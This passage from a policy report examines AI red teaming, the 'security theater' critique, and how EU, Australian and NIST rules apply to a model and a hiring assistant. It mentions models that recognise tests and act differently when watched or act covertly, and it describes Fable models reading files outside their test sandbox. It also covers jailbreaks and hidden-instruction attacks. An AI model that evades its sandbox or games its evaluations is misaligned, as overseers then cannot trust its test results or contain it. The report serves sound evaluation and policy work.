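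Results from other experiments conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. The effect probably varies between models and types of behaviour, so a developer would have to measure it for each new model.

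*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of whether a model was aligned because the model appeared to recognise the test. Withholding the assessment was more useful than issuing a favourable one, which readers would have had no way to discount.

The possibility that a model recognises a test mainly casts doubt on the tests it passes. If a tester gets the bank's chatbot to reveal an account number, the leak is real whether or not the model recognised the test. The bank can reduce this doubt by inserting attacks into realistic conversations and recording how often the model's visible reasoning mentions a test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

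### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies and governments that present red teaming as a cure for every risk come close to "security theater", a show that reassures people without protecting them. They based this on the six early exercises described at the start and on 104 research papers.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. A developer can reasonably fix a fault and then release the model, but companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful answers, and none came with a full account of its cost. Companies had no common standard for what they should report.

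The testers' working conditions also affected what they found. Members of the public and paid online workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to harms that were easy to trigger, so harms that took longer to trigger could go untested. Teams of specialists, from inside or outside the company, had fewer limits on their time. Feffer and colleagues doubt that an internal team would ever recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often lack the power to enforce it.

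The research was similarly unbalanced. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. A company that copied the most common research methods would therefore learn more about whether its chatbot could be rude than whether it could expose a customer's account.

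*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, published by the research institute Data & Society in 2025, found that practitioners still disagreed about what belongs in a red-team exercise. One security specialist said that much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking they should have done anyway, and that red teams should look for what nobody has considered. An AI safety specialist in industry saw red teaming as a substitute for good evaluation methods, which generative AI still lacks. If both are right, companies are using red teaming for two purposes, and a short exercise may serve neither well.

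The study also criticises limiting red teaming to prompts. Military and security red teams examine the organisation as well, because accidents often result from normal routines. At the bank, such a team might find that nobody reads the chatbot's error reports at weekends, which no prompt would reveal. The study adds that participants in public events can test only systems that companies have already built, so they have little say in what gets built.

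The best reply to the critics is that red teaming finds faults and companies fix some of them. Even Feffer and colleagues found that in every case, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. In a recent example from Anthropic's September document, an outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its closed test environment, and further investigation showed that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same security hole. Anthropic's internal tests hadn't caught this. The company has since added a measure of such escapes to its automated checks.

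OpenAI describes a cycle of attacks, fixes and new tests, in which it tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods for the improvement. This is good evidence that OpenAI acts on what its testers find. The 91.5% is weaker evidence of how Astra will cope with a determined outside attacker, because OpenAI chose the attacks, and the experiments above show that a good score can fall quickly when someone devises new ones.

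The criticism therefore applies more to the claims people make about red teaming than to the practice itself. A bank that red-teams its chatbot for a week and fixes four leaks has made its customers safer, but it has no basis for calling the chatbot "secure" in its brochure.

### What follows for the wording

Article 55 and Australia's 2024 standard both leave room for a company to run a published list of attacks and call it adversarial testing. Such a list helps check that old faults haven't returned, which is how OpenAI uses its earlier jailbreaks. But the jump from 11% to 81% shows how much such a list can miss. A clause on red teaming should require testers to rerun old attacks and also require people who can adapt their attacks to the product to search for new ones.

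It should also require a statement of how much effort the testers made, because nobody can interpret a clean result without one. Anthropic gives a good example when it reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests. Companies already have to give the AI Office this sort of information under the EU Code, but NIST's profile and the Australian guidance don't call for the testers' hours. The statement should also list which safeguards were on, since safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%.

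Tests need to be repeated after certain events as well as on a schedule, because attackers improve even if the product stays the same. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Few banks could test that often, but they could at least retest after every change of model and whenever a serious new attack becomes public.

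Companies often object that publishing results would help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues addressed this concern by publishing the success rates and their testing software while keeping most of the successful attacks private. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and sent the full data to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which worked on an open-weight model but didn't transfer to any closed one.

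For the bank, a clause that covers all this could be quite short:

> People who did not build the chatbot must test it before launch, after every change of model, and after any serious new attack becomes public. Each time, they must rerun all earlier successful attacks and spend at least ten working days devising new ones. The bank must publish the testers' hours, their access, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use, and the success rate for each type of harm after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

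Ten days would be excessive for a café's menu chatbot, whose owner could spend an afternoon on it and publish that figure instead.

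## One model and one product under the three frameworks

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 floating-point operations and offers it in the EU, Australia and the United States. A second firm, which has no model of its own, uses it to build a hiring assistant that reads CVs, ranks applicants and drafts a short reason for each ranking. The second firm sells the assistant to employers in the same three places.

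Only the EU requires adversarial testing of the model, while the Australian and American texts recommend red teaming. None of the three frameworks requires red teaming of the hiring assistant, and only NIST recommends it by name.

### Which class each one falls into

The model's training compute was four times the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, but well below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the revoked American reporting rule. The model may also fall outside Australia's planned duties for the "most technologically advanced" models, because Meta trained a model with about as much compute in 2024.

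The hiring assistant is on the EU's high-risk list, but Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that only sorted CVs by date of arrival could qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly counts as profiling. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, which may give firms with borderline tools more certainty.

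Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites a tool that prioritises job applicants as an example of AI that can cause far greater harm than, say, a stock-ordering system. But the Centre recommends red teaming only to developers of general-purpose AI, and a product built for one task is probably "narrow" AI under its definitions. The product's effect on applicants' careers does not bring it within the recommendation, though the recommendation might apply if the firm let recruiters use the assistant for contracts, emails and anything else they liked.

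The table assumes the developer has signed the EU Code and both products are new. The date in the first row of each case applies to the whole column unless a cell lists a different date.

| Question | European Union | Australia | United States (NIST AI 600-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model:** is red teaming required? | Adversarial testing required from 2 August 2025; red teaming is one form (Art. 55(1)(a)) | Recommended since October 2025, as one example of a safety evaluation (5.3.1) | Recommended since July 2024 (MS-2.7-007 and others) |
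| Who does it? | The developer's staff (Recital 114) and normally outside evaluators (Code, App. 3.5) | The developer (5.3.1); insiders or outsiders review the tests (5.3.2) | People not directly involved in developing the model (MS-1.3-003) |
| Against which harms? | Systemic risks (Art. 55(1)(a)), including the Code's four (App. 1.4) | For example, cyber attacks, CBRN, jailbreaks and privacy (5.3.1) | Mainly security, privacy and bias (MS-2.7-007, MS-2.10-001, MS-2.11-002) |
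| When? | In particular before first release (Recital 114) | Before deployment (5.1.2) | Regularly (MS-4.2-001) |
| What record? | Evaluation documents (Annex XI, Section 2) and a Model Report (Code) | Tests and outcomes (5.1.3) | Testers' instructions (MS-2.8-002) and a test history (GV-1.5-003) |
| Who may see it? | The AI Office, in confidence (Art. 55(3)) | Customers, researchers and regulators, within the limits of commercial secrecy (4.3.2) | Those who approve the release (MS-2.3-003) |
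| What if the developer skips it? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, from 2 August 2026 (Art. 101) | No penalty under 5.3.1 | No penalty under any of the actions |
| **Hiring assistant:** is red teaming required? | Unmentioned; testing and resistance to attack required from 2 December 2027 (Arts 9(6)–(8), 15(5)) | Unmentioned for this product; testing recommended since October 2025 (5.1.2) | Recommended since July 2024 (MS-2.11-002 and others) |
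| Who does it? | The firm is responsible for the tests (Art. 16(a)) | The firm (5.1.2); insiders or outsiders review the tests (5.3.2) | People who know or represent the context of use (MS-1.3-002) |
| Against which harms? | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights (Art. 9(2)); attacks (Art. 15(5)) | Harms in the firm's risk assessment (5.1.2), including unwanted bias (2.1.5) | Mainly security, privacy and bias (MS-2.7-007, MS-2.10-001, MS-2.11-002) |
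| When? | Before sale, and earlier as appropriate (Art. 9(8)) | Before deployment (5.1.2) | Regularly (MS-4.2-001) |
| What record? | Technical documentation, kept for ten years (Arts 11, 18) | Tests and outcomes (5.1.3), and an entry in a register (4.1.1) | Testers' instructions (MS-2.8-002) and a test history (GV-1.5-003) |
| Who may see it? | National authorities (Art. 18); employers see the tested performance levels (Art. 13(3)) | Employers, before they deploy it (4.1.7) | Those who approve the release (MS-2.3-003) |
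| What if the firm skips it? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the testing duties (Art. 99) | No penalty under 5.1.2 | No penalty under any of the actions; in Texas, one less route to a defence, from 1 January 2026 (s. 552.105(e)(2)(B)) |

### High-risk, but with no instruction to red-team

The developer has to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon, a risk that has little to do with hiring. The firm's hiring product could unfairly reject thousands of people, yet the firm has to infer from the EU's general rules on resisting attacks that it needs adversarial testing.

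In Australia, the firm had clearer advice under the 2024 standard, which recommended adversarial testing for products that run on large language models.

NIST's action MS-1.1-006, which covers feedback or red-teaming by affected communities, fits the assistant best. The firm could invite people with foreign qualifications or long career breaks to submit CVs and see how the assistant ranks them. They could raise cases an engineer might not think to test, such as a six-year gap spent caring for a parent.

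### A launch on 1 December 2027

If the firm starts selling the assistant in the EU even one day before the high-risk duties begin, it may never have to carry out the tests in Articles 9 and 15. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under the July 2026 amendment the requirements apply to a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards.

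The exemption also covers later sales, because it depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, according to the recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026). The firm could therefore sell the assistant to a new employer in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A competitor that launched an identical product a day after the cutoff would have to meet them all.

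This rule makes sense for a lift or an X-ray machine, which a manufacturer may sell unchanged for years. It is less suitable for software that strangers attack with new methods every month, because it gives the firm a reason to leave an old design alone. However, the exemption may not last long for a product built on someone else's model. When the developer retires that model, the firm has to switch to another, which would probably count as a significant change. Orrick also notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. Laws on discrimination and data protection apply even while a system is exempt.

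### The firm may never see the model's test results

Under the EU Code, the developer sends its adversarial test results to the AI Office and gives separate documentation to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a copy of the Code's Transparency chapter, covers that documentation, while the Safety and Security chapter covers the records of adversarial testing. The firm could therefore build its assistant without learning which attacks got past the model's safeguards.

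Under Australia's voluntary guidance, the developer should share its test methods and results with customers as far as commercial secrecy allows, along with its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A supplier to an Australian employer may therefore get information that it can't demand under the EU's documentation rules. In Europe, it would have to negotiate for that information in its contract.

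The two companies also answer to different regulators. Orrick reports that the AI Office has sole authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the developer launched its own hiring assistant, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product. Because a separate firm built this assistant, a national authority supervises it, and that authority's file need not contain the developer's tests.

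### What the published crosswalks match

A company that wants to avoid duplicate work might look for a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one framework with those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists none for the final EU AI Act, the Code of Practice or the Australian texts. Its only entry on the Act, from January 2023, compares NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the proposed law. It lists one crosswalk for NIST AI 600-1, hosted by NIST (2025), which covers Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that either document fully covers the other.

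Some crosswalks match little more than headings. One on the NIST (2025) site pairs NIST's Govern 1, on policies and procedures for managing AI risk, with three headings in ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment. One of those headings is "5.1 General". Both documents deal with organising the work, but the match gives a red team too little detail to plan a test.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) matches "pre-release safety tests" under the EU Act with NIST's Measure and Manage functions. Its stated aim is to align the purpose of controls, not to show compliance article by article. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) is more detailed because it maps the elements of the NIST profile to individual controls in a separate catalogue. Even in a mapping this detailed, two clauses mapped to the same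 control may call for different testers or different attacks.

The developer may get more from the mapping that accompanies the Berkeley profile. Barrett and colleagues map their guidance, which includes actions from NIST AI 600-1, to the final EU AI Act. But they caution that the profile doesn't contain all the guidance needed for particular applications, so the hiring firm would still need other guidance.

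The crosswalk from Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre compares the 2025 guidance only with the 2024 standard. It also refers readers to clauses that don't exist, including 3.5.2 and 4.5.2.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that many crosswalks mislead because they hide differences that better wording can't remove. These include differences in legal force and in what each text covers. The EU Act regulates a system and the companies responsible for it, whereas NIST's framework concerns how an organisation manages risk. The Act also assigns many risk levels from a list, while NIST expects organisations to assess risks in context. The hiring assistant is high-risk under the Act because of its purpose, even if it does well in every test.

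Dhiman nevertheless proposes a single library of controls and evidence for the Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in a long-term field study, and it doesn't cover Australia. But it separates reusing a test result from reusing its legal effect, and companies can easily confuse the two. A company can often use the same result under more than one framework, but the result usually won't have the same legal effect under each.

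### One programme in two halves

One test programme could supply most of the evidence for all three frameworks, but the developer would have to test the model and the firm would have to test the assistant, because neither company's tests can replace the other's.

For the developer, the EU Code is the best starting point because its testing rules are the most demanding. CSET also thinks it may influence expectations outside Europe. Suppose four teams each spend 20 business days testing the Code's four specified risks, a total of 80 team-days. The developer then adds five team-days each for privacy, bias and watermarks, which NIST includes but the Code doesn't specify. These additions are about 16% of the new total of 95 team-days. A developer that had done only those 15 team-days of testing would need to do the other 80 before selling the model in Europe under the Code.

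The developer would also need different paperwork for each place:

- **For the EU**, outside evaluators' results, the Model Report and records kept for at least ten years, a period the Future of Life Institute gives in its overview of the Code.
- **For Australia**, a documented decision by the person accountable for the model, an independent review of the test methods, and a version of the results for customers. The outside evaluators could do the review if the developer asked them to examine its methods as well as the model.
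- **For the United States**, a record of the instructions given to red-teamers and an account of how the findings affected the release.

The firm could also use the same 1,000 realistic applications to test for bias (by swapping names), manipulation (by adding hidden instructions) and leaks (by asking for other people's details). Each test would provide evidence on the EU's requirements, Australia's acceptance criteria and at least one of NIST's red-teaming actions.

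The sample should be large enough for the strictest use of the result. In the earlier hiring example, 200 pairs were too few to tell whether the tool met the threshold of 97% matching pairs. If 985 of 1,000 pairs match, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.5% to 99.1%, which is entirely above the threshold. The firm should set that threshold before testing, as Article 9 requires. It should also use the same threshold in all three places, because it would be hard to justify giving Australian applicants a less fair version of the tool.

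These three tests don't cover everything in the frameworks. If the firm fine-tunes the model, it should also test for data poisoning, which both Article 15 and NIST's profile cover. To comply with the EU AI Act, it also needs signed and dated test reports, a declaration of conformity and instructions that state the tested performance levels. To follow the Australian standard, it should arrange an independent review and give employers the results before they start using the assistant. To follow NIST's profile, it should involve people who know how hiring works and record what it told them to look for.

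The developer and the firm also need to keep sharing information after launch. If the developer updates the model, the firm's old results may no longer hold, and if the firm discovers a new way to manipulate the rankings, the developer's other customers may be vulnerable too. A contract could require both to share successful attacks promptly. It could also require the developer to give 30 days' notice before any change of model, so that the firm has time to rerun its 1,000 applications before employers use the new version to reject anyone.
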